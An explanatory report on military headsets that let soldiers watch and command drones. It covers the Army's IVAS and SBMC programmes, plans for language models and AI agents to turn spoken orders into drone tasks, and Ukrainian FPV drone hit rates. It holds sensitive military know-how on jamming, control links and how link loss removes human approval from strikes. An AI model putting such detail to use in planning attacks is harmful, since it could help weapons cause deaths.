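# Linking soldiers and drones through virtual-reality interfaces, and whether it leads to autonomous weapons

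## Headsets, drones and the links between them

A drone is an aircraft that flies with no one on board. For most of the history of armed drones, people on the ground have steered them and chosen their targets. Armed forces are now building headsets with displays that let a soldier watch a drone's video and send it orders. Critics of autonomous weapons, and some enthusiasts for them, claim that this is a step toward machines that fight on their own. People dispute the claim because the equipment relies on a person to watch and make judgements, which seems the opposite of autonomy, but it often comes with software that takes over part of that work.

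### Headsets

Virtual reality (VR) headsets replace the wearer's view with a computed or remote scene. Augmented reality (AR) headsets keep the wearer's view and lay information over it, such as an arrow on a street or a marker above a friendly position. Military programmes often call AR "mixed reality". Most current infantry programmes use AR because a soldier on foot has to keep seeing the ground and the people nearby. Most pilots of small drones steered by live video wear closed goggles, which shut out daylight and show only the camera's view.

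The term "virtual reality" describes those goggles only loosely. *Virtual Reality and Technologies for Combat Simulation* (1994), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defined VR as an interactive experience in which a person deals with a simulated environment as if it were real. The feeling of being there may be much the same for a drone pilot, but the pilot's goggles show live video of a real place, where a mistake can kill someone. The looser usage is now common, and it does no harm as long as nobody takes "virtual" to mean that the drone or the people under it are simulated.

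### The control loop

An operator flying a drone from a distance has to correct its course constantly. The drone's camera takes a picture, a transmitter sends it over the video link, and the operator's screen or goggles display it. If the drone is drifting left of a doorway, the operator pushes a stick to the right. Another transmitter sends that movement over the command link, a small computer on the drone turns it into motor speeds, and the drone shifts. The next picture shows whether the correction worked. The video link and the command link make up the control link, which can run over radio, satellite or fibre-optic cable.

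A much faster control loop runs inside this one. A small drone with four rotors would tip over almost at once without its flight computer, which reads motion sensors and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. No person could react that fast, so even a drone that a pilot flies "by hand" is partly automatic. Software can also take over more of the flying, so that the operator marks a point on a map and the drone flies there by itself. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person gives machines goals and watches them instead of steering them. None of this automation involves choosing a target, and arguments about autonomy go wrong when they treat flying and targeting as the same thing.

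Latency is the delay that builds up while equipment compresses, sends, unpacks and draws the video, and while the operator's command travels back. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so if the picture is a tenth of a second old, the drone is almost three metres ahead of where its pilot sees it. Pilots who see no response to a command tend to push harder, and then both corrections take effect together. Low frame rates cause related trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment's history of simulators mentions studies from the early 1970s, when computers drew training scenes at 20 frames a second, in which pilots performed worse at lower rates.

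Satellite links add a delay that no engineering can remove. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down. Sending video one way and a command the other takes half a second, before any processing. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) gives the cruising speed of the Predator, an American drone, as 80 knots, at which it would fly some 20 metres in that time. The delay is tolerable in level flight at 15,000 feet but dangerous just above a runway. Predator crews took off and landed over a direct radio link, and controlled the aircraft by satellite once it was about 150 miles from its launch point.

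Jamming drowns out a control link or a satellite navigation signal with radio noise. In open air, the strength of a radio signal is proportional to the transmitter's power and falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is five kilometres from the drone and an enemy jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer's noise reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the operator's commands. This favours the defender, because an attacking drone flies away from its operator and toward the defender. Operators can respond with stronger transmitters, antennas that concentrate the signal in one direction, or radios that hop between frequencies. They can also replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it.

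The effect of jamming depends on which signal it hits. If noise drowns out the command link, operators can still watch the drone but can no longer control it. If it hits the video link, their commands still get through but they cannot see where the drone is going. Loss of satellite navigation may leave both links working but deprive the drone of a reliable position. Designers must decide beforehand whether software will make the drone hover, land, return home or continue the attack in each case. The less commanders can rely on the link, the more they gain from a drone that can complete its mission without one, and this is part of the case for autonomy whether or not operators use headsets.

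### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into steps in several ways, but five steps are enough here: find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. The Predator's first missile strike in combat, on 7 October 2001, shows all five. In Whittle's account, a crew followed the Taliban leader Mullah Mohammed Omar and some followers from his residence in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside, which covers the first two steps. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American campaign, ordered the shot, and the crew fired a Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile. It wrecked a vehicle and killed a couple of men "assumed to be Omar's bodyguards". The word "assumed" suggests how hard it is to assess a strike using only an overhead camera.

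The "loop" that a human can be in, on or out of is this sequence of steps, not the control loop that keeps the drone flying. A person in the loop performs the decide step for every attack, and no strike follows without that approval. Software may still find the target, or fly the drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has picked, which engineers call terminal guidance. With a person on the loop, software decides and strikes while the person watches and can call the attack off. With a person out of the loop, nobody performs any step between activating the weapon and the strike, though somebody may look at the damage later. Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in detail, but such weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Weapons with a person out of the loop are the clearest case.

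Control of a drone's flight can therefore be separate from the decision to attack. A drone that travels on autopilot and dives under terminal guidance still has a person in the loop if someone chose the target and approved the attack. A pilot can also steer the whole way toward a target that software picked out and labelled. The three labels describe who performs the decide step, but not how much that person could see or how long they had to think.

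If the link fails, a drone that needs approval for each attack should not attack, but one that needs only the absence of a veto will go ahead. Jamming can therefore move a person from on the loop to out of the loop without anyone changing the rules. Latency has the same effect on a smaller scale when a veto takes longer to reach the drone than the drone takes to reach its target.

### How the parts came together

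Immersive displays and armed drones developed largely separately. The displays began with a headset that the electronics company Philco built in 1961, which showed its wearer video from a camera in another room and turned the camera as the wearer's head turned. The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland then replaced the camera with a computer. His 1968 paper, *A head-mounted three dimensional display*, describes spectacles with two miniature picture tubes and half-silvered mirrors, which let the wearer see the room and the computer's drawings at once. The drawings could appear in mid-air or line up with a map or a desk top. This would now be called AR. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research funded part of the work.

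A mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling, or a set of ultrasonic transmitters, measured where the wearer's head was. Special-purpose circuits then redrew the scene from that position, at up to 3,000 lines and 30 frames a second. The objects were transparent wire frames, and the wearer could move only within a space about six feet across and three feet high. Sutherland added a computed picture that changed with the wearer's viewpoint, so the wearer could operate the machine by looking around.

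At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, the engineer Thomas Furness took up the idea because fighter cockpits had filled with more instruments than a pilot could follow. His *A Super Cockpit for the Metaverse* (2024) describes the F-16 as having one operator for 50 computers. Furness dates his first helmet-mounted display to 1967 and his full simulator, the Visually Coupled Airborne Systems Simulator, to 1981; the Office of Technology Assessment dates its demonstration to 1982. Its successor, the Super Cockpit of 1986, added voice commands, spoken replies and three-dimensional sound. Defense News (2016) described it as "a cockpit the pilot wears". According to Ohio State University's *Virtual Projection*, the aim was to let a pilot fly through a simulated landscape by nodding and pointing.

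So Furness made the headset a way to give orders as well as to see. He also worked with two viewpoints that designers of drone interfaces still have to choose between, the view from inside the aircraft and a "God's eye" view from above the whole scene. Dean Kocian, who worked on such displays at an Air Force laboratory on the same base, thought they had enormous potential, but he conceded in *Visually Coupled Systems (VCS)* that nobody had rigorously shown they were better than an ordinary cockpit.

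SIMNET, short for "simulator networking", put many people into one artificial battle. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the new name of Sutherland's sponsor, started it in 1983. In *SIMNET and Beyond* (2015), Miller, who managed the team that wrote its software, calls it the first "shared virtual reality" system of its kind. SIMNET used screens instead of headsets. Crews sat in tank-like boxes with the screens mounted where the vision ports would be, as the Office of Technology Assessment described in *Distributed Interactive Simulation of Combat* (1995). Each simulator tracked its own vehicle and sent the others updates when something changed. Between updates, the others estimated the vehicle's position as if it were holding its course and speed. This kept network traffic low, and it is still a sensible way to handle a low-bandwidth or slow link.

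SIMNET's more relevant contribution here was a program for running the opposing side. By Miller's count, four experienced controllers could manage a simulated Soviet regiment of 120 tanks and 330 other armoured vehicles, or more than 110 vehicles each, because software drove the individual vehicles. This was an early demonstration of supervisory control on a large scale. But the figure is a poor guide to how many real drones one person could manage. Every message on SIMNET's network was true by design, so no one had to work out from a blurred picture whether a shape was a tank or a tractor, and no enemy was jamming the network.

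Arming the Predator joined the remote camera to a weapon. The Air Force had tried this before. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* records that an Air Force squadron fired a Maverick missile from a remotely piloted Firebee in December 1971, but the Air Force never put the armed version into operation. The Predator began as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, commanders who could see its video had to describe terrain and buildings aloud to pilots who could not see it. In September 2000, still-unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice filmed a man whom intelligence analysts believed to be Osama bin Laden. On the second occasion, Whittle writes, no submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles.

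By then General John Jumper, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, had already ordered engineers to fit the Predator with Hellfires. In February 2001 they fired the first live Hellfire from a Predator in flight, using the aircraft's own laser to mark the target. A consultant worked out how to fly the Predator from the United States. The signal went to a satellite over Southwest Asia, down to an antenna in Europe and across the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable. The crew that fired on 7 October 2001 sat in a ground control station in the car park of the Central Intelligence Agency in Virginia. A crew could now find and strike a target on another continent over one control link, without an immersive display.

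A few weeks later, in December 2001, Christopher Manuel, a Special Forces warrant officer whose unit was about to search caves in Afghanistan, went to the Air Force office responsible for the Predator and asked whether his team could see the drone's video before going in. In early January he helped test a shoebox-sized receiver in California, which had a small screen and a six-inch antenna. It showed troops the drone's video, but the Predator's crew still flew the drone and fired its weapons.

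## Combat headsets for infantry and what they let a soldier order

The receiver that Manuel tested gave troops a drone's view of the ground, but they had to carry a screen and look down at it. The US Army intended the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) to put that kind of information in front of an infantry soldier's eyes. It bought almost 10,000 of the headsets and has decided not to field any of them. It is now paying several companies for prototypes of a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). Those companies promise a headset that lets its wearer send drones on missions, which IVAS barely attempted.

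### IVAS and its tests

IVAS was an AR headset that Microsoft developed from its commercial headset, HoloLens. The soldier wore a see-through display in front of the eyes, along with a small computer, a radio and three batteries. Thermal and low-light cameras let the soldier see in the dark. The display could also show a compass, a map and the positions of other soldiers. A short-range wireless link brought in the picture from the rifle's sight, so the soldier could aim without raising the rifle to one eye. The radio passed data between soldiers in the same company, a unit of roughly 100 to 200 people.

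The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether new equipment works in soldiers' hands, reported on the programme each year. According to the 2022 chapter, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Army wanted to make infantry deadlier in close combat by improving their communication, movement, awareness and shooting. It also wanted squads to train and rehearse in the headset they would fight in, and planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

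Microsoft began the work in November 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) values the agreement at up to $22 billion over ten years. The Army stayed far below that ceiling. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion.

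*Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (DoD Office of Inspector General, April 2022) warned that the Army might be buying a headset soldiers would not wear. The Army had surveyed soldiers after its tests and changed the headset in response. But the auditors found that it had never set a minimum level of soldier acceptance, because Army policy did not require one. Without a minimum, no survey result could count as a failure. The auditors said up to $21.88 billion was at risk, which was the contract's ceiling and not a forecast of the loss. David Patterson, a spokesman for the Army office that buys soldiers' equipment, told Army Times (2022) that the Army had defined measures for the prototypes and saw soldiers' acceptance as "a factor, but not the only factor". He had a point, since soldiers can dislike equipment that helps them, but they have to wear the headset to benefit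 from it.

A few weeks later, in May and June 2022, an infantry company tried IVAS 1.0 at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. It carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and night, with both sets of equipment. DOT&E reported that the company did better on its missions with the usual equipment. On the range where soldiers worked in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. They complained of poor vision in low light, limited peripheral vision, and trouble shooting and telling friend from foe.

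Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain, nausea, dizziness or neck strain. Stars and Stripes (2022), citing a summary by the head of the test office, reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours. If both statements count the same people, at least two in five of all the soldiers had symptoms within three hours, on missions that lasted three days. Headsets can cause these symptoms in several ways. Weight at the front of the helmet strains the neck. If the picture from a night camera lags behind a turn of the head, the eyes and the inner ear give the brain conflicting signals, so latency matters even when the camera is a few centimetres from the eye.

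The soldiers in the trial knew their usual equipment much better than the headset, which probably favoured the old equipment. Unfamiliarity might explain their slow shooting but is unlikely to explain their nausea. DOT&E wrote a year later that it could not judge the effectiveness of IVAS 1.0, because the Army would not mass-produce that version. The trial is weaker evidence about commanding drones, since DOT&E's description of it includes no use of them.

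Microsoft gave version 1.1 a better low-light sensor. For version 1.2 it redesigned the display and narrowed the field of view from 70 degrees to 60. The Army and GAO disagree about how good the result was. In spring 2025 a two-star general told Breaking Defense that the Army had "really great feedback from soldiers on IVAS 1.2". An Army spokeswoman later told Task & Purpose, for *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, that version 1.2 had improved low-light vision and reliability enough but was "unaffordable to produce at scale". GAO concluded that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. The Army cancelled an independent test, planned for April 2025, that might have settled the disagreement. Its budget request for 2025 included $255 million for 3,162 headsets, or about $80,000 each.

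### From Microsoft to Anduril

In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to let it transfer its headset contract to Anduril, an American arms company. Palmer Luckey, one of Anduril's founders, had earlier founded the VR headset company Oculus. The Army agreed in April. DOT&E recorded that in the same month the Army stopped testing and producing the IVAS headset and gave the successor programme its present name. Defense Daily reported that the old contract became SBMC-Architecture, which covers software and making different companies' equipment work together.

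The existing headsets are going into storage, though the Army may use some of them for tests. GAO called them "obsolete" (Army Times, 2026). The Army also has more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2, which stand in for SBMC hardware until the new devices are ready, and soldiers have worn them on duty at the Mexican border. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, told a House hearing in June 2026 that fast-changing requirements had led the programme to adopt "immature technologies", which caused redesigns, delays and higher costs. This is relevant to SBMC because ordering drones by voice is less mature than anything IVAS was meant to do.

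### The competition to replace it

In September 2025 the Army chose two teams to build SBMC hardware. Anduril received $159 million and works with Meta, which owns Facebook and makes consumer headsets. Rivet, a start-up in Washington, received $195 million and works with the data-software company Palantir, according to Janes. The contracts cover 18 months of rapid prototyping. In March 2026 the Army added a third team under Elbit Systems of America, the American branch of the Israeli arms company Elbit. Elbit America (2026) announced a contract worth $120.5 million, with the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton writing the software. Elbit America already makes night-vision goggles.

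The designs share a name but differ considerably. Military Times describes Anduril's device as resembling IVAS, while Rivet has built a pair of toughened smart glasses, the Hard Spec. A third design, from the software side of the programme, joins the American company L3Harris's existing night-vision goggle to Anduril's software. Janes reported that the two companies planned to have a prototype ready for an Army exercise in summer 2026. The goggle was part of the equipment soldiers preferred to IVAS in 2022. Adding data to something soldiers already wear willingly looks less risky than building a new headset, even if the result is less impressive.

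By October 2026 the Army had not picked a winner. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, said the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes. Anduril told reporters in August that it had delivered its first-phase systems and tested them with the 75th Ranger Regiment near Seattle about two weeks earlier (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*, the company had built hundreds of them. It plans to supply hundreds of improved prototypes, with a horizontal field of view almost 70% wider, for tests from early 2027. A company official said in Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* that Elbit America planned to deliver and test its prototypes during 2026.

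The Army may reduce the number of competitors in 2028, so large-scale production before then is unlikely. The House Armed Services Committee supports the programme but wants to watch it more closely to avoid another IVAS, Defense Daily reported. The delivery figures, which come from the companies, show that hardware exists but don't measure how well soldiers fight with it.

People easily confuse SBMC with EagleEye, a separate Anduril headset. Defense Daily, for example, illustrated its August report on Anduril's SBMC hardware with a picture of EagleEye. EagleEye moves the battery from the helmet to the soldier's armoured chest plate to address the neck pain that IVAS caused. Anduril developed it with its own money, an investment Luckey has put at "hundreds of millions". The Army's contract pays for SBMC prototypes, which the Army will test under conditions it sets. A successful EagleEye demonstration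 at a trade show is therefore no evidence that Anduril's SBMC hardware has passed an Army test.

### One order, from request to strike

On 18 May 2026, MIT Technology Review described how Anduril expects a soldier to use such a headset in an attack. The soldier makes a request aloud, and a language model turns it into commands. Anduril's Lattice software merges data from the available sensors while a drone goes to search. The software then proposes a strike, and the chain of command decides whether to approve it. Anduril is describing a system it wants to build. Parts of it already exist, and the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

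The first step is to translate the soldier's words into instructions for a drone. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and engineers can make it answer in a fixed format instead of in prose. Suppose a soldier says, "Find the vehicles behind that ridge." The instructions must specify which area to search, what to look for and what to do if the drone finds something. Software must also choose which drone to send. The soldier's words supply only part of this information. Software can't identify "that ridge" without the soldier's position and direction of gaze, which a headset can measure.

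A language model accepts much looser wording than the voice-command system in Furness's 1986 cockpit, but it can also fill a gap in an order with a plausible guess. A careful designer would have the headset draw the search area over the landscape and wait for the soldier to confirm it. Some developers restrict the use of their language models in weapons. The public evidence that a language model can interpret a soldier's orders in a headset is Anduril's own account.

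The evidence for Lattice is stronger. The Congressional Research Service quotes Anduril's claim that the software can "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". Roughly, the software merges reports from different sensors by comparing them. Suppose a drone's camera and a ground radar each report a vehicle, with a position, a time and a margin of error. If the two reports are close enough together, the software treats them as one vehicle and displays a single marker, which it moves as new reports arrive. Merging errors can make two vehicles appear as one on the display, or one appear as two. A marker can also stay at a vehicle's last detected position long after the vehicle has driven away.

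Classification means the software also attaches a label such as "truck" or "tank". By the time the soldier sees a marker, software may already have done much of the finding and identifying.

The Army has tried Lattice in a larger project called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new command network for whole divisions. Anduril's *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) described an exercise in which command posts received data from the company's Ghost-X drone and an Army radar as a single picture. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reported that the Army chose Lattice in June to carry the network's shared data, after months of testing that involved two companies. Ceder's *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) reported that in October the Army gave Anduril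 a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the network. Equipping every unit will take years, and GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) warned that the Army lacked detailed schedule and cost information for its long-term battlefield network.

These exercises show that Lattice can combine sensor data at command posts. A headset adds difficulties because it has to fit the data over a moving wearer's view, run on batteries and depend on a small radio. The shared picture is also a valuable target for an enemy. The Congressional Research Service warns that an intruder who gained control of SBMC could distort the picture, make the system misidentify people, or take command of American drones. All the soldiers relying on the picture could then make the same mistake at once.

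After translation and merging, the drone has to search. Many drones can already do this on autopilot, so the new part is sending one from a headset. Soldier Systems Daily published the claim that individual soldiers can command drones from their displays "without a dedicated drone pilot". The Army was already interested in this under IVAS. In August 2024 it gave IVAS 1.2 to two infantry squads in Washington state, partly to show that the headset's network could support robots. DOT&E listed that purpose but reported no result for it. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described flying very small reconnaissance drones as a potential use of SBMC.

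The phrase "without a dedicated drone pilot" could also mislead. Supervisory control removes the need for a trained pilot to fly the drone, but somebody still has to look at what it finds, and in this design that may be the soldier who asked for the search.

Anduril (2026) says that its first exercise with the Army's 4th Infantry Division linked a sensor to a decision or to an "effector", the military term for a weapon or another means of acting on a target. The exercise took place on a command network, and the company's account of it is not evidence that a headset can handle a strike from start to finish.

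Approval by the chain of command keeps a person in the loop, but that person may be several kilometres from the soldier who made the request. The approving officer would probably see a marker, a label and perhaps some video, all passed through the same software. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Approval adds a second judgement if the officer asks the soldier what is really behind the ridge, but it adds much less if both rely on the same label.

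Approval also takes time, and the companies advertise speed. In its announcement, Elbit America promises soldiers who "decide in milliseconds". A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light, so no one can judge whether a target is lawful that fast, let alone consult a superior. The phrase is advertising, but it makes approval sound like a delay to remove.

The radio link to the commander may also fail. Smack Technologies, a Californian start-up, is designing a wrist-worn device for troops who lose contact. Its software would store the commander's goals and limits and suggest options based on them. Co-founder Andy Markoff told Military Times that the operator would still make the decisions. A person would remain in the loop, but it would be someone at the front with a machine's advice instead of a commander with staff and time. Smack expects a working prototype within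 a year.

### Commanding an agent that commands drones

Marra told Military Times that Rivet's longer-term goal is for soldiers to command AI agents, which would control robots and drones. An agent is a program that receives a goal, chooses the steps toward it and carries them out. Marra wants soldiers to speak to it "in common language, not command language". In his example, a soldier tells a drone that there is a target over a hill and asks it to circle there and send back video.

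A soldier using an agent would leave more choices to software than one using a language model that only interprets orders. An interpreter turns one request into one set of commands, which the soldier could check before a drone takes off. An agent would keep issuing commands as the situation changed. If the first drone ran low on power, the agent might send another, and if the hilltop were empty, it might widen the search. Marra also wants an agent and a robot to be able to "task each other". A drone that detected movement could then request a second drone from the agent without a person giving that order. The soldier would know the goal and perhaps the outcome, but would have to reconstruct the steps between them afterwards.

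None of this requires an agent to choose whom to attack. Marra's example contains no weapon, and an agent that manages reconnaissance could leave every strike to a person. But his wording shows a subtler risk, because the soldier calls the thing behind the hill a target before the drone has sent back any video. A human pilot might ask how the soldier knows, while an agent might pass the word on to the next program as a fact. The approving officer could then mistake a guess for an identification. A designer could prevent this by making the software record who first applied a label and on what evidence.

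Rivet's 70 prototypes do not show that such an agent exists. The Hard Spec began as a way to give infantry targeting and navigation information, and the company has since found more ordinary uses for it, such as showing a mechanic the steps of a rarely performed repair. The mechanic also follows software's suggestions, but a wrong instruction about an engine is easier to notice and usually easier to correct.

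### Whether soldiers can spare the attention

Jonathan Wong of RAND, an American policy research organisation, objects to these headsets because they take up a soldier's attention. A soldier on patrol is already watching doorways and rooftops, listening to the radio and keeping track of the rest of the squad. A see-through display leaves the street visible behind a drone's video, but a soldier who studies the video for ten seconds is not watching the street and may miss what happens there. A seated drone operator can also have too much to watch, a problem that experiments with many drones have tested, but usually does not have to look out for someone about to shoot from across the road.

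The manufacturers argue that soldiers already divide their attention and that a headset would reduce the problem. Taylor (2026) reports in *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army* that Elbit America says its system will spare soldiers from switching between devices. Anduril's design could also help, because a spoken order leaves both hands on the rifle and one merged marker is quicker to read than several video feeds. The argument is reasonable for headsets that show a few simple things, such as the position of friendly forces or the direction of a threat. It is weaker for a headset that also makes its wearer responsible for a drone, because the soldier then takes on a job that a specialist used to do.

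The 2022 trial supports Wong's concern to some extent. Soldiers using IVAS engaged targets more slowly and complained of limited peripheral vision, even without a drone to manage. But poor optics and night vision could account for much of that, and a better display would help with both. The Congressional Research Service lists "cognitive overload" among the possible drawbacks of SBMC that Congress could ask GAO to study.

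Markoff's answer is to move the display from the face to the wrist. He compares Smack's device to the sleeve that holds an American football quarterback's list of plays, which the player glances at and then ignores. He also says that eyewear fogs up in the jungle. Markoff has a product to sell, but a wrist display has the real advantage that the wearer chooses when to look. A headset can offer the same choice only if its software rarely interrupts, which becomes harder as the Army connects more sensors and drones to it.

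The tests planned for 2027 could measure how many nearby people and threats soldiers miss while they have a drone in the air. The Army would need to repeat the Fort Bragg comparison with the same soldiers on the same ranges, and give some of them a drone to direct as they move.

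## Flying a drone through goggles

The US Army is testing headsets that would let a soldier send out a drone without piloting it. In Ukraine, soldiers in closed goggles already fight with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer by live video. Most FPV drones carry an explosive charge into the target, so they fly only once. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on 38 interviews and puts Ukraine's 2025 output at 4.5 million. The pilots do by hand most of what SBMC's designers hope to give to software, so the war is the best available evidence of what a person in a headset can do with an armed drone.

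### The crew and the goggles

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer with an FPV team in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. As he explains in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), the pilot wears the goggles and steers while a navigator gives directions. The navigator can usually see the pilot's video as well as pictures from reconnaissance drones following the target. The cheap drones have no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot has to recognise the terrain from the air and needs the navigator's help. In the best conditions, the drone hit its target about 15 minutes after the strike request.

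Much of the attack happens outside the pilot's view. Before the FPV drone takes off, a reconnaissance crew has usually found the target and a commander has asked for the strike. The pilot still has to recognise the target when it comes into view, and can turn away until the last moment. The explosion destroys the camera, so a second drone has to film the result. A person is in the loop throughout, but the pilot often relies on other people's judgement about what the target is.

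Closed goggles suit this work because daylight would wash out the picture on an open screen. A picture that fills most of the pilot's view also makes a branch or a power line easier to spot in time. Both the goggles and the drones came from drone racing. The drones are agile but unstable, and Jajcay writes that they can't really hover or fly slowly. The camera usually points straight ahead, so a pilot who turns their head sees the same picture, unlike the wearer of Philco's 1961 headset. To look around, the pilot has to turn the whole drone.

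A pilot in closed goggles can't see nearby threats. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, writes in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) that pilots also have to stay in one place while they fly. Wong's objection to combat headsets was that a soldier on patrol has no attention to spare for a drone. An FPV team avoids this problem by having one person focus entirely on the drone while the others handle everything else.

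That takes a lot of skilled people. The basic Ukrainian course for drone pilots lasts about five weeks, but Jajcay thought its graduates needed more practice, and training a highly skilled pilot could take months. Most of the pilots he met had learned on the job. Even experienced ones regularly missed their targets or flew into trees.

### How often the drones hit

Jajcay recorded that the drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43% of his team's flights. The team also turned down many requests because of weather, technical faults or jamming. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30%. Together the two rates imply that the team declined between 30% and just over half of the requests it received.

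Enemy jamming ended 31% of flights, more than half of the failures. In about 10% of flights, the drone hit the target but its charge did not explode. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about ended another 3%, and interference from other drones ended at least 3%. If these categories don't overlap, roughly one flight in ten failed for some other reason, such as a flat battery or a crash. These figures exclude the quarter of all drones that had a fault and never took off.

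Jamming disrupted the work of Jajcay's team even when it brought down no drones. When Ukrainian forces planned to jam, the team sometimes had to wait several hours. Infantry with portable jammers switched them on at the sound of any drone, without checking whose it was. Russian jammers also stopped Russian drones. As many as a dozen teams shared a handful of radio frequencies, and a team might wait half an hour for its turn.

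A hill or building between the pilot and the drone can block the radio signal, which also weakens as the drone descends toward its target. Pilots sometimes lost control just before impact, leaving nobody steering, and had to hope that momentum would carry the drone to the target they had chosen.

Jajcay's figures describe one team that used older radio equipment in one of the most heavily contested sectors. Molloy reports that many FPV drones have since moved to digital video links that hop between frequencies, which makes the drones harder to jam and their video harder to intercept. Anyone with a suitable receiver could watch the older analogue video and see what the pilot was about to attack.

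Broader evidence suggests that his team was not unusual. In RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025), Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Molloy says Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or more than 2.4 million over the year. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones had hit 819,737 targets in a year. These totals imply roughly one hit for every three drones at best, and some of those hits came from bomber drones, which drop their load and return.

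Watling reports that armoured vehicles with suitable protection can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. Most flights by Jajcay's team were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and fewer than one in ten achieved a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. He thinks NATO armies should buy mortars instead, because a shell costs less than $100 and an FPV flight about $500.

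His comparison slightly understates the drone's value. At a success rate of 43%, each hit costs about $1,160 in drones, but a mortar crew may also need several shells to hit something small. Hit rates also leave out the threat of drones, which may keep tanks out of battle even when the drones hit nothing. Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank commander, told Reuters for *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) that armoured vehicles no longer enter open fields, and his own tank stays hidden under netting. Watling writes that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025. In May 2023 it had detected 470 on the southern part of the front alone. Mines and artillery also destroy tanks, so FPV drones are not the only cause of the decline.

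### What share of losses drones cause

By nearly every estimate, drones cause most losses in the war because both sides use so many of them. Molloy attributes 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys, and about 80% of battlefield casualties, to small drones. Zelensky claims that drones destroy more than 80% of enemy targets. A battalion commander with the call sign Condor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that drones made 90% of his unit's hits. All these figures include bombers and other drones, not just FPV drones.

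These similar numbers measure different things. Molloy gives 60% to 70% as a share of equipment, while Jajcay had often heard the same range as a share of casualties. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, who attributed 70% of injuries near the city of Pokrovsk to FPV attacks along the roads. His data came from a single medical facility that he did not identify. Hospital counts also leave out people who died before they reached a doctor.

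Most counts of hits begin with video, which favours drones because an FPV drone films its own approach and a shell does not. If a mortar disables a truck and an FPV drone then flies into it, the video shows a drone destroying a truck. Jajcay's experience suggests this happens often. Video can also make damage look worse than it is. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggested, because Russian crews recovered and repaired many of the rest.

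Casualties are even harder to count. Ukrainian officials said their drones had killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026. Emil Kastehelmi, a Finnish military analyst, noted in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) that Ukraine's reports don't separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to combat. Ukraine also has an obvious interest in reporting high numbers. Soldiers' accounts offer a partial check, but the Australian Army Research Centre warns that soldiers tend to generalise from success with one system, and that their accounts conflict because each has seen only part of the war. The evidence supports the claim that drones cause most losses, but it doesn't support a precise percentage, especially for FPV drones alone.

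### Fibre-optic cable as an answer to jamming

A drone that unspools a hair-thin fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming and leaves the pilot in control. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* notes that these drones are also hard to detect, because many defences rely on picking up radio signals. Light travels through 20 kilometres of cable in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the cable adds almost no delay. The pilot can also fly the drone along a corridor or down into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its link.

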